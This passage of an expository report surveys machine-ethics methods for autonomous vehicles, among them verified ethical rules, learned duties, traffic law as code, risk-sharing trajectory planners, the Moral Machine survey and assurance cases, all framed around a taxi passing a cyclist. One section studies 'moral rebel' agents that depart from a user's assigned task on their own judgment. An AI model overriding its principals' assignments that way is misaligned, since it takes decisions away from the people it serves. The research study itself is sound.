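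In a second case, the aircraft has to make an emergency landing. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) explains that the team checked every combination of possible landing sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on an empty road only if no empty field was available. The tool examined the program itself, whereas in ordinary model checking engineers check a separate model that may not match the software, as *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains.

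A fixed ranking suits emergencies better than everyday driving. The program records only whether a plan risks violating a duty, not how likely or serious the violation is. If the taxi passes a cyclist, it might injure her, but if it waits, another vehicle might run into it. The two plans would tie under the rule "do not harm people". The team designed the ranking for cases where the aircraft's normal plans had failed, and assumed that those plans were already ethical.

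Even a correct proof can confirm the wrong rule. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that should have evacuated its occupants during a fire at night. Its decisions followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. The designers had given having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. The occupants needed light to find their way out, so evacuating them meant using a bad effect to achieve a good one, and the system did not do it. Each assumption had looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved the design.

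They therefore recommend that engineers prove that the program follows its ethical rules, and also test the rules on situations where people already know the right answer. A taxi company could start with an injured cyclist in an empty street at night. If the formulas imply that the taxi should drive on, something is wrong with the formulas.

### Learning what counts as a reason

Designers may not be able to think of every rule in advance. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) has an agent learn moral reasons from correction. Dargasz starts with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results, and adds a separate component that reasons about duties.

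Her agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could push into the river, and people who have fallen in and will drown unless it rescues them. At first it may ignore a drowning person and continue its delivery. A "moral judge" then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds a rule linking a person in the water to a duty to rescue them. It can also learn which duty takes priority when it can't fulfil both.

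The agent treats prohibitions and tasks differently. A filter called a shield can block actions that would push someone off the bridge, while a separately trained network can carry out a rescue. In the first tests, the agent learned its reasons from the feedback and behaved as they required. However, the tests took place in a simple simulated world, and the judge was a program with fixed rules. They show that an agent can learn a judge's existing rules, but not that a panel of people would give it consistent or wise ones.

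The agent could learn to push one person off the bridge to save another. Dargasz thinks this is arguably sound reasoning, but anyone who considers doing harm worse than allowing it would disagree. The logic permits either order of priority, so the judge makes the moral decision. If a taxi company used this method, the judges should include cyclists and pedestrians as well as its own staff.

A system can also learn duties by watching people who obey them. In *Differentiable Modal Logic*, a model learns the rules of a pedestrian crossing from law-abiding drivers. Their behaviour did not cover about 81 of the 384 possible situations, so the researchers added an expert-written rule. Duties often matter most in rare situations, so a company should not expect to learn all its duties from recordings of ordinary traffic.

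Makarova and Abbas start from a duty that people have already written. The agent earns a reward for its task, such as arriving quickly, and a separate formula limits how it may do that task. For a taxi, the formula might require a 99.9% chance of leaving the cyclist at least 1.5 metres. Their algorithm looks for the most rewarding behaviour that satisfies the formula. It finds a local optimum, so a very different way of driving might be better, and they have tried it only on small sample problems. Keeping the duty separate from the reward is still a good design, because saving the passenger time cannot make up for violating the duty.

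### The Highway Code as a program

Traffic rules are a natural place to start because lawmakers have already written them down. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, translated rules on junctions from the British Highway Code into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can process. The sentences convert into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, so lawyers and engineers can read and discuss the same text that the vehicle uses.

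Sartor and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation with three roads and two junctions, one with traffic lights and one with stop signs. Before entering a junction, a vehicle checks the rules for permission. Simulated cameras record any vehicle that moves through a red light, whether or not it had an excuse. A validator then checks whether the law allowed the action. It classifies an ordinary car's violation as punishable and an ambulance's as excused.

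The simulation demonstrates the design but does not measure how well it would work in real traffic. A company could still use the division of labour to review justified breaches, such as crossing a solid white line to shield a fallen cyclist.

Advice such as "take extra care" raises the same difficulty as ISO's policy on showing respect. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that vehicles may need additional rules to apply such advice.

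### Agents that depart from their task

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) compared five designs for deciding when an agent should depart from its assigned task, as when a taxi carrying a passenger stops for an injured stranger. Each design controlled a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with five people to save and several hazard zones. A user assigned the vehicle one person to rescue. It could carry two people at once, and each person had to be picked up within 45 units of time.

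The researchers ran every design on the same 1,000 random maps and treated entering a hazard zone as a breach of a norm. The table gives results for the version in which hazard zones did not slow the vehicle.

| Design | Helps others on the way | Avoids hazard zones | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned person rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
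| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful design keeps its commitment to the assigned person by making a detour only if it can still reach them in time. Even so, it saved more people per run on average (1.54) than the utilitarian-deontic design (1.36), which makes no such check.

In another version, the norm helped because crossing a hazard zone slowed the vehicle down. The amoral design rescued the assigned person in 72.6% of runs, against 81.2% for the dutiful one. In the version in the table, avoiding hazards brought no benefit that the experiment measured, and the deontic design failed to rescue 189 assigned people whom the amoral design saved. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues report that three designs never broke the norm, but this is a moral success only if the norm is worth following.

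The dutiful design would also be wrong for a taxi if a company copied it directly. In the experiment, the assigned task was to save a life, so it made sense to protect that task from detours. A taxi's task is usually to get someone across town, and a taxi with this design would leave an injured cyclist in the road whenever helping her would make its passenger late. The company would have to rank emergencies above the commitment to the passenger.

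### From the model to the road

In nearly all these methods, as in planners that express duties as costs, people choose the values, rankings or priorities. Writing the duties in logic doesn't remove that choice, but it lets an automatic checker show what follows from it. A city that licenses driverless taxis could require the company to check a list of formulas and publish the results. Residents could then object to a specific result, such as "the taxi may refuse to yield when merging", which is much easier to discuss than a table of weights.

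The formulas also depend on what the vehicle perceives. Dennis and colleagues prove that their aircraft chooses the most ethical plan only "to the best of its beliefs", and Sartor and colleagues assume that sensor readings are correct. Engineers can allow for some errors with a safety margin. If a taxi's measurement of the gap may be wrong by 20 centimetres, it should pass only when it measures at least 1.7 metres, so that the true gap is at least 1.5. But a margin doesn't help if the software misclassifies a fallen cyclist as a bag of rubbish. The taxi could then drive over her without its software detecting a broken rule. The company therefore needs evidence on how often perception fails, and for which people, as well as any proof about decisions.

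A proof about a simple model of driving software may not hold for a neural network that replaces it. In 2024 Dennis and Fisher thought that formally verifying purely learned ethical behaviour might be beyond current methods, and suggested testing it instead. Better theorem provers would solve only part of the problem, because someone must define precisely which camera images contain a cyclist before anyone can prove that a network always gives cyclists enough room.

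Engineers can avoid some of this by keeping the final decision out of the network. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that rule-based components make a system's high-level decisions, so that engineers can verify them. In a taxi with a learned planner, a driving action policy like those in ISO 39003 could make those decisions. An end-to-end system would need a separate description of the scene for the policy to use.

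Strauss and Mitsch add monitors that run while the vehicle is moving and check whether the change between successive measurements is possible under the model. If the car in front brakes harder than the model allows, the monitor detects that the proof no longer applies, and the taxi needs a fallback. Before a pass, it can stay behind the cyclist. Halfway through, sudden braking could leave it right beside her, so engineers have to verify the fallback as carefully as the pass itself.

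## Dividing risk among road users

A taxi is halfway past a cyclist when a van pulls out of a side road. The taxi can't stop in time, so it will hit the van unless it swerves into the cyclist. Philosophers have long studied such choices through the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a variant, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reports that Hauser and colleagues found that about 90% of people thought it permissible to divert the trolley, but only about 10% thought it permissible to push the man. One person dies instead of five in both cases, so people evidently consider more than the number of deaths.

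### What millions of people chose

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) describes the Moral Machine experiment, in which Awad and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to a website which of two people or groups a self-driving car should kill if it could not stop. Each visitor judged 13 such cases, shown as simple drawings. For example, the car might kill a child if it kept going and two women if it swerved. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

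They then calculated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than its opposite. For example, if visitors spared the young in 74.5% of cases and the old in 25.5%, the difference would be 0.49.

| Visitors tended to spare | Rather than | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| People | Pets | 0.58 |
| More people | Fewer people | 0.51 |
| Younger people | Older people | 0.49 |
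| Law-abiding pedestrians | Jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| People of high social status | People of low social status | 0.35 |
| Fit people | Unfit people | 0.16 |
| Women | Men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 |
| People the car would hit by swerving | People in its path | 0.06 |

Answers varied by region. The researchers grouped countries into a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster, the last made up of Latin America and countries with French influence. Visitors from the Eastern cluster, which included many East Asian countries, gave much less weight to youth. In countries with more economic inequality, visitors were more inclined to spare people of high status. Too few people from African countries took part for the researchers to identify an African cluster.

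The website offered no way to refuse the choice. Bigman and Gray repeated some of the questions in surveys and added a third option, under which the car would treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between children and elderly people, 96.1% would save the children. With the third option, only 22.2% would, and 77.3% chose equal treatment. Only the new option did not mention killing, so some people may have thought that nobody would die under it. But after Bigman and Gray corrected the wording, 61.1% still wanted the car to treat young and old equally.

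Awad and colleagues replied that visitors to their website could adjust their priorities with a slider at the end, and that the strong preferences remained. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people may have been reluctant to contradict the answers they had just given.

People's views on whether the car should save the larger group are less clear. Paulo and colleagues report that in the corrected survey 81.6% still wanted to save the larger group and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer consulted the survey's supplementary data and believes these two figures are swapped. If he is right, 81.6% chose equal treatment, which would be surprising because only 39.7% did so in the first survey, where the wording favoured it. "Equal treatment" is also ambiguous. It could mean ignoring age and status, or tossing a coin, in which case the car would kill the larger group half the time.

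Even a perfect survey would not settle what a car ought to do. The philosopher John Harris compares the experiment to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues answer that philosophers can be wrong too, and that research has not shown philosophers' intuitions to be more reliable than other people's. That is a fair objection to leaving the matter to philosophers, but it doesn't make the majority right. As Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, a population that is 70% elderly might vote to save the elderly. Regulators should know what the public thinks, because people may reject vehicles that behave in ways they find repugnant. But the fact that most people would rather save someone of higher status does not justify the car's behavior to the person it kills.

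### The German rules

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister ruled out any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition, when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbade setting one victim off against another, but thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, regretted that citizens had no opportunity to state their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

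Germany put part of this into law in 2021. According to Hölzer's summary, the Act requires a vehicle's accident-avoidance system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If every option would cause some harm, the system must consider the importance of what would be harmed and give human life the highest priority. If human lives are at risk whatever it does, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

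These requirements leave open whether a vehicle may kill one person to save two. Older German law gives little help. In a classic example, two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can carry only one, and one pushes the other off. German legal doctrine treats this as illegal but excusable, because the law cannot demand that people sacrifice themselves. On the prevailing view, however, this excuse applies only to someone whose own life is at stake, and an engineer programming a taxi is in no danger. Paulo and colleagues argue that such programming needs new rules, because an engineer decides in advance for situations that will recur, while the sailor acts once in an emergency.

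Utilitarians, who want the best total outcome, have a serious objection to the ban on using personal characteristics. They might save a child before an 80-year-old because the child has more life to lose. In a later book that Hölzer reviews, Paulo and Kirchmair respond by appealing to the human right to equality. They use human rights as a tie-breaker when moral theories and public opinion give no clear answer. Hölzer doubts that this adds a new moral reason, because people who already think everyone's life counts equally would reach the same conclusion without it. There is also a practical reason for the ban, because present systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, so a car that tried to favour children would sometimes favour a short adult.

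### Whether "first in, first out" is fair

ISO takes a similar position in clause 7.4.12 of ISO 39003. A vehicle should not base its decision on personal attributes, and should protect human life even if this damages property or causes minor injuries. If lives are at risk on both sides, the decision should depend on how many people are at risk on each side, if the difference is evident. If the numbers are roughly equal, the vehicle should follow a rule from queuing theory called "first in, first out", or FiFo. It responds to the first person it detects, for example by steering round them, and tries to complete the manoeuvre. ISO calls FiFo one of several possible solutions.

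The rule is quick to apply, and it keeps the vehicle from reversing its decision. A taxi that recalculated every tenth of a second whom to save might swerve between two people and hit both.

Serving people in order is fair in a shop because the person at the back will usually be served too. But someone whom a car detects second may die, despite having done nothing to deserve a lower place. FiFo could still be fair if the order of detection were pure luck, since everyone would have an equal chance, as in a lottery. Hölzer points out, however, that sensors have more difficulty detecting smaller objects, including children, so a taxi would tend to detect an adult before a child at the same distance. FiFo could therefore have much the same effect as choosing by age, which ISO forbids.

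FiFo is therefore arbitrary, and probably biased as well. Before using FiFo, a company should check in recorded traffic how often its vehicles detect each group first. If the order favours some groups, a random choice would be fairer, though many people would find it callous.

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, makes the better suggestion that vehicles brake by default instead of swerving. He bases this partly on UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 lane-keeping systems. The regulation allows a vehicle to swerve only if doing so is at least as safe for everyone as braking, causes no collision on the predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably. Swerving adds new uncertainties, such as people the sensors have missed or a loose surface at the roadside.

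Under this rule, the taxi in the opening example brakes, hits the van at a lower speed, and leaves the cyclist unharmed. The regulation still allows the vehicle to swerve if braking would mean hitting five people and the next lane is empty. Braking by default also means engineers do not have to rank possible victims, whom the vehicle often cannot count accurately in an emergency.

### Two paths past a pedestrian

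An autonomous taxi can rarely predict with certainty that a manoeuvre will kill someone. It can only estimate the probability, in ordinary driving as well as in emergencies. If it moves half a metre to the left to give a pedestrian more room, it also moves closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts a small amount of risk from the pedestrian to the passenger.

Risk is usually calculated as probability multiplied by harm, and planners can calculate it for each person on each path. If harm runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible), a 1% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.4 is a risk of 0.004. The table compares two invented paths, with risks far higher than those of normal driving.

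| | Pedestrian | Passenger | Total | Highest individual risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Path B | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0 |

A planner that minimises total risk picks path A, while one that minimises either the highest individual risk or inequality in risk picks path B.

The argument for path A is that it leads to less harm overall. Path B adds 0.002 to the passenger's risk to take 0.001 off the pedestrian's, so if every vehicle chose path B, more people would get hurt. Many people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, and they would be safer on the whole if vehicles chose path A. The argument for path B is that the passenger chose the journey and benefits from it, while the pedestrian just happened to be there. The objection to judging a fleet by total deaths rests on the same argument.

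Equality cannot be the only aim, however. Suppose a third path gave each person a risk of 0.005. A planner designed only to equalize risk would choose it over path A, although it is worse for both people. A planner should therefore combine several principles.

### A planner that counts everyone's risk

The best-known attempt comes from the Technical University of Munich. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that they published in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following year. It repeats four steps:

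1. It generates many possible paths and calculates every road user's risk on each.
2. It sorts the paths into those that are physically impossible, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and those that are valid.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available category.
4. It selects the path with the lowest cost.

The second step matters most to a cyclist. If overtaking her would exceed the maximum risk and the vehicle can stay behind her, it does so, however much time passing would save.

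For valid paths, the planner adds up penalties for risk, slow progress and discomfort. If no path is valid, it counts only the risk penalty. That penalty combines four principles. The first is to keep the average risk low, and the second is to keep the differences between people's risks small. The third, called maximin, is to minimise the greatest harm that anyone might suffer. The fourth, responsibility, is to give less weight to the risks faced by people who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. The planner also assigns motor vehicles a little responsibility simply because they are heavy. A fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk.

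To estimate harm, the planner first calculates how abruptly a collision would change each person's speed:

Δ*v* = *M* / (*m* + *M*) × relative speed

Here *m* is the mass of the person's own vehicle (or of the person, if on foot) and *M* is the mass of whatever hits them. If a 1,500 kg taxi travelling at 30 km/h hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle and is riding in the same direction at 15 km/h, her speed changes by about 14 km/h and the taxi's by less than 1 km/h. A statistical model based on US crash records converts this change into the probability of a serious injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and people without such protection. The model also accounts for which part of the vehicle is hit, but not for anyone's age or gender.

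Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the AV's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. In the 100 riskiest moments, their planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish planner did, while the AV's own risk was similar. In the simulated collisions, however, their planner and the selfish one did similar harm to people outside the AV. They attribute this to the small number of collisions and inaccuracies in their risk model.

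The researchers weighted the principles equally as an example, and left out responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the autonomous vehicle. When the paper came out, the Technical University of Munich said it would test the software on the road in a research vehicle.

### The criticism of the planner

Later in 2023, Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, published in the same journal. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of their objections, that some of the principles are taken out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Others who cite the critique add that it is unclear how the Munich team selected its principles, how the planner resolves conflicts between them, and how its decisions fit the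 law. Geisslinger and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

The principles conflict, but this is not a fault in itself, since the reasons for paths A and B conflict too. A planner with only one principle would be consistent but would ignore something that matters. The designers still owe the public an explanation of how much each principle counts, and equal weights chosen as an example do not provide one.

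The complaint about context is strongest against the maximin principle. The Munich team took it from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it to compare ways of organising a whole society, but their planner applies it to a single manoeuvre and considers how bad a collision would be, regardless of how likely it is. A planner using this principle alone would accept a one-in-ten chance of breaking someone's leg to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, which almost no driver would do.

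The team reduces this problem by raising the harm to a power, which makes the number smaller. But equal weights still don't guarantee equal influence. If the worst possible harm is 0.8 and the average risk is 0.003, the power would have to be about 26 to make the two figures equal. Choosing the power is therefore as much a moral decision as choosing the weights, because maximin would dominate the decision if the power were much lower and would hardly affect it if the power were much higher.

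The responsibility principle is also doubtful. The Munich team wants it to discourage people from stepping in front of AVs just because they know the vehicles will stop. However, a child running after a ball breaks the same rule as an adult showing off, and the software may not be able to tell them apart. The researchers admit that it cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for his life. Society can fine people for jaywalking without making vehicles less careful about hitting them.

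### Risk from the other person's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the AV's perspective. They say it overlooks two ways in which risk can differ between road users. The first is severity, but this criticism seems overstated, since the harm formula gives the cyclist a much larger figure than the taxi. Their second point, that road users differ in how well they can predict one another, is better. An AV that overtakes through another driver's blind spot can predict its own movements exactly, but the other driver may not know it is there.

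Their own planner therefore estimates how uncertain each road user is about the AV's next move. It has three settings. The egoistic one considers only the AV's risk, the altruistic one considers only other people's, and the collective one averages the two. They ran it in 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, at merging points and on a US highway, and varied how well other road users could predict the AV.

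Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the AV's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered every other road user's risk by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages start from different baselines, so they do not show whether total risk fell. Tolksdorf and colleagues also calculated total risk, and it was no higher with the collective setting than with the egoistic one in any category. The altruistic setting did worst, because it put the AV in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer.

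Being considerate to others did not slow the AV down much. At the T-junctions, it travelled about 52 metres on average in both the collective and egoistic settings. However, the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because methods for estimating it are at an early stage.

The planner also drove more assertively when others could predict it well. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap between two cars, but when the drivers were less certain what it would do, it waited for a larger gap. This makes sense between cars, but a cyclist who can predict what a taxi will do may still not want it to pass close by.

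### Learning to limit risk

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a driving program by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for progress, speed and comfort, and trained it to keep a separate "ethical cost" below a limit. They took this cost from the Munich planner's formulas for average risk, equality and maximin. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so they made the program revisit them more often during training.

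They trained it on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo's vehicles and tested it on 75 others. The table compares average risks under the strictest limit with those of a similar program trained without any ethical cost.

| What the program tried to limit | Risk to the AV | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| The AV's own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

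Most of the reduction in risk to others came from having the AV account for its own risk, since avoiding a collision protects both sides. Considering everyone's risk reduced the risk to others further, but results varied so widely between scenarios that 75 may be too few to measure the difference reliably. Li and Okhrin suggest that protecting others also makes the AV itself safer. This held under the two stricter limits, but under the loosest one the AV's own risk was lower in the selfish version (0.025 against 0.031). In a simpler version of the program, considering everyone's risk under the strictest limit left others at more risk than the selfish setting did.

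In one test, which resembled the case of the taxi and the cyclist, the AV was behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The program with no ethical cost tried to overtake and left an uncomfortably small gap. Two of the partly simplified programs made similarly risky attempts, while the full program stayed behind. This is encouraging, but the researchers calculated the risk to cyclists and pedestrians from their recorded future movements, with some random error added, whereas a taxi on the road would have to predict those movements.

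### When equal weights favour the close pass

In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) evaluate a vehicle's path by how well it serves the reasons of the people it affects. They designed the method to check the tracking condition for meaningful human control.

In one example, a cyclist is riding at 5 km/h on a road with double solid lines and no oncoming traffic. A policymaker wants the vehicle to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants enough room and doesn't want a car behind her for long. The vehicle can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Each person gives every path a score between 0 and 1, and the method combines the scores using weights.

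With equal weights, the small gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last. A considerate driver would avoid the small gap, even though the ranking may seem fair because everyone counted equally.

The formulas help to explain this result, because a long wait lowers the cyclist's score far more than a close pass does. If the vehicle is one metre inside her comfort distance, her score at that moment falls by 18%, but if it has followed her closely for ten seconds longer than she likes, her score falls by 86%. The researchers chose the rates at which the score falls, though they cite a study in which cyclists grew uncomfortable when a vehicle followed them. Other rates could produce a different winner, even with the same equal weights.

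The choice also changed with the weights. A higher weight for the cyclist favoured the large gap, and a higher weight for the policymaker favoured staying behind. In some places a small change in the weights switched the manoeuvre. The researchers included a "balance function" to penalise weightings that neglect someone. However, it multiplies every path's score by the same number, so it cannot change which path is chosen for a given set of weights. Its only effect on the ranking is to create a tie when someone's weight is zero.

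The researchers present their method as a way to reveal conflicts, which it does well, and they do not recommend the close pass. They also suggest working backwards from a vehicle's behaviour to the weights that could have produced it. A regulator could use this to find out how a company values a cyclist's comfort without seeing its code.

### Who should choose the weights

Suppose a planner chooses between paths A and B by considering only average risk and inequality, as the Munich planner defines them. Path A has an average risk of 0.0025 and a difference in risk of 0.003, while path B has an average risk of 0.003 and no difference. The planner picks path A only if average risk has more than six times the weight of inequality, and sensor data cannot determine whether it should.

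Geisslinger and colleagues want road users to reach a consensus on the weights, and plan to survey people's preferences. They also raise the possibility of letting individuals choose. Passengers may decide how smooth their ride is, but letting them set any weight that affects other people, such as how much a pedestrian's safety counts, would be a mistake. As the team notes, passengers have an incentive to choose vehicles that protect them at all costs.

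Surveys about weights have the same weakness as the Moral Machine, since the answers depend on the options and wording. Few people could say whether inequality should count a sixth as much as average risk. People could more easily rate vehicles passing at different distances, and a public authority could turn their ratings into limits that companies' weights must respect.

### How uncertain the harm estimates are

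Good weights do not help if the risk figures are wrong. If the software underestimates harm to pedestrians by half, the pedestrian's true risk is 0.008 on path A and 0.006 on path B, and the total is 0.009 on both. Path A then has no advantage, even for someone who cares only about the total. If the error is larger, path B has the lower total, but the planner would still choose path A.

An error of that size is plausible. The Munich harm model draws on US records of police-reported crashes, so it misses many minor injuries to cyclists. It also has to estimate each vehicle's mass and the angle of a possible collision. In calculating the probability of a collision, the researchers accounted only for uncertainty about how other road users will move, and left out errors in detecting people.

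A fall that bruises a 20-year-old can break an 80-year-old's hip, so a harm model that ignores age will underestimate the older person's risk. The German rule forbids weighing lives by age, for good reason, but protecting everyone equally may require knowing who is easily hurt. A company can avoid this conflict by assuming that any pedestrian might be frail. Its vehicles would then drive more cautiously near everyone, without having to estimate anyone's age.

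The planner also leaves out fright, as the safety standards do. It assigns zero harm to a close pass without contact, whatever the weights, so designers would have to add a separate term for fright or set a minimum gap.

### Whether a right can be a cost

Any planner that adds separate factors into one score lets a gain in one offset a loss in another. The Munich planner can choose a valid path with slightly more risk because it is faster. Li and Okhrin's program earned 25 points for arriving, and lost 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. The points are a training device rather than a judgement about the value of a life, and the program also had the separate limit on risk. Even so, it is odd to put a person's safety on the same scale as a completed journey.

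People who believe in rights object that some things should not be traded for benefits to others. If a cyclist has a right not to be put in serious danger for someone else's convenience, the company violates it even if the passenger saves an hour. A defender of weighing risks against benefits can answer that a right against all risk, like a strict duty to obtain consent, would end traffic altogether. Society already trades safety against speed when it sets speed limits. The defender could also give danger to people so much weight that convenience almost never outweighs it.

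Both sides have a point, and a planner can accommodate them by using limits as well as trade-offs. The Munich team's maximum acceptable risk is one such limit. A maximum of 0.0035 per person rules out path A, and the planner may then weigh time and comfort among the remaining paths. The taxi can still move, but no benefit to its passengers can justify exposing the cyclist to a risk above the limit.

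However, the limit has to protect each person. Li and Okhrin's limit applies to the program's expected total cost over time, so careful driving elsewhere can offset a dangerous pass of one cyclist. This helps control a fleet's average risk but gives no guarantee to any particular cyclist. A limit on each manoeuvre isn't enough either, because someone who cycles to work along a busy taxi route may be passed 20 times a day, each time within the limit. A company should therefore also add up the risk on each street and reroute its taxis if the same people keep bearing it.

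In an emergency, every path may exceed the limit. The Munich planner then chooses among them using its risk weights, so the arguments about equality and responsibility apply again. Braking by default would settle many of these cases with less calculation. The limit is more useful earlier, when the taxi is still behind the cyclist and can wait.

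## Assurance cases for ethical claims

A company that caps the risk to each cyclist still has to convince others that its taxis respect the cap and that the cap is low enough. Tests and driving records can support the first claim, but the second also needs moral reasons. Engineers already combine reasons with evidence in safety cases, which the new UN rules require, and several researchers have extended the format to ethics. A safety case is one type of assurance case, which can be about any property someone wants to demonstrate, such as security or fairness.

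*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 Windscale fire. Regulators set goals and left developers to show how they met them, because detailed rules tend to lag behind fast-changing technology. The same approach suits ethics, since nobody can list in advance everything an autonomous taxi should do to treat people considerately.

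### The parts of an assurance case

Many engineers draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument. The diagram is a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what readers should believe | The taxis do not frighten cyclists to save passengers time |
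| Context | Fixes the terms and conditions | Level 4 taxis on city streets with limits up to 30 mph |
| Strategy | Explains how smaller claims support the main one | Cover every situation in which a taxi comes up behind a cyclist |
| Sub-claims | State what must be true for the strategy to work | The taxi never passes with less than 1.5 metres; cyclists are comfortable with that gap |
| Evidence | Supports the sub-claims | Track tests, cyclists' ratings, records of complaints |

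An assurance case gives "defeasible reasons" for its main claim, a phrase quoted in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022). New information can overturn these reasons, unlike a valid mathematical proof. A defeater is anything that gives readers a good reason to stop believing part of the argument. A video of a taxi passing a cyclist at 80 centimetres would defeat the sub-claim about the gap. The evidence from cyclists' ratings would be weaker if every rater was a young man on a racing bike. Even sound ratings, if they came from a dry test track, would be weak evidence about a wet street at night. A careful author looks for defeaters before a critic does, then answers them or narrows the claim.

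### From an ethical position to a design

Menon and Alexander (2019) designed an ethics assurance case for AVs in *A Safety-Case Approach to the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*. They start from the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, which several designs can satisfy while placing the risk on different people. More sensitive obstacle detection, for example, misses fewer pedestrians but makes the vehicle brake more often for objects that aren't there, which endangers whoever is behind. Developers choose between such designs partly on ethical grounds, but have had no established way to record their reasons.

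The process has seven phases:

1. Check that the developers follow a professional code covering matters such as honesty and rigour. Serious concerns can stop the project.
2. Identify the legal, social and ethical norms where the vehicle will drive, including what people there expect of an AV.
3. State the ethical position that the vehicle's behaviour should reflect, and turn it into design and safety requirements.
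4. Build the vehicle to those requirements.
5. Test whether it meets them, and return to phase 3 if it doesn't.
6. Monitor vehicles in use for behaviour that nobody planned, and return to phase 2 if it conflicts with the ethical requirements.
7. Withdraw the vehicle when something better replaces it or when there are legal, ethical or other reasons to do so.

Phase 3 links ethics to engineering through a risk profile, which is a policy for trading one risk against another. Suppose that cyclists and vehicle occupants are equally large groups, that cyclists suffer 90 injuries a year and occupants 40, and that engineers can prevent 50 injuries in total. Under a profile called "fairness in improvement", they would prevent 25 in each group, leaving 65 among cyclists and 15 among occupants. Under "fairness in outcome", they would prevent 50 injuries to cyclists, leaving 40 in each group. A company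 that promises only to be fair has not specified which of these profiles its engineers should follow.

A taxi company might take the position that nobody should endanger or frighten a cyclist to save a passenger's time. In Britain, the relevant norms would include the Highway Code's 1.5-metre passing distance. In its risk profile, the company would accept longer journeys, and perhaps a slightly higher risk of another car hitting a waiting taxi from behind, in exchange for less risk to cyclists. Engineers would then set a minimum passing gap, with a margin for measurement error. After launch, the company might discover that its taxis now wait so close behind cyclists that the cyclists feel hounded. The taxis would meet the passing gap requirement but violate the ethical position behind it, so the company would have to return to phase 2.

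Menon and Alexander deliberately do not recommend any ethical principles, which gives developers a lot of freedom. In an example from an earlier draft of their paper, a company programs its AV to avoid children in preference to adults because it fears for its reputation if its AV is the first to injure a child. In Germany, this policy would fail the sub-claim that the vehicle complies with local legal norms, because the law forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. It might succeed somewhere without such a law. The process can therefore show that a company did what it said it would do, which is useful to a regulator, but a company could use it equally well to support a selfish position or a considerate one. Menon and Alexander leave a trial on a real system to later work.

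### The PRAISE pattern

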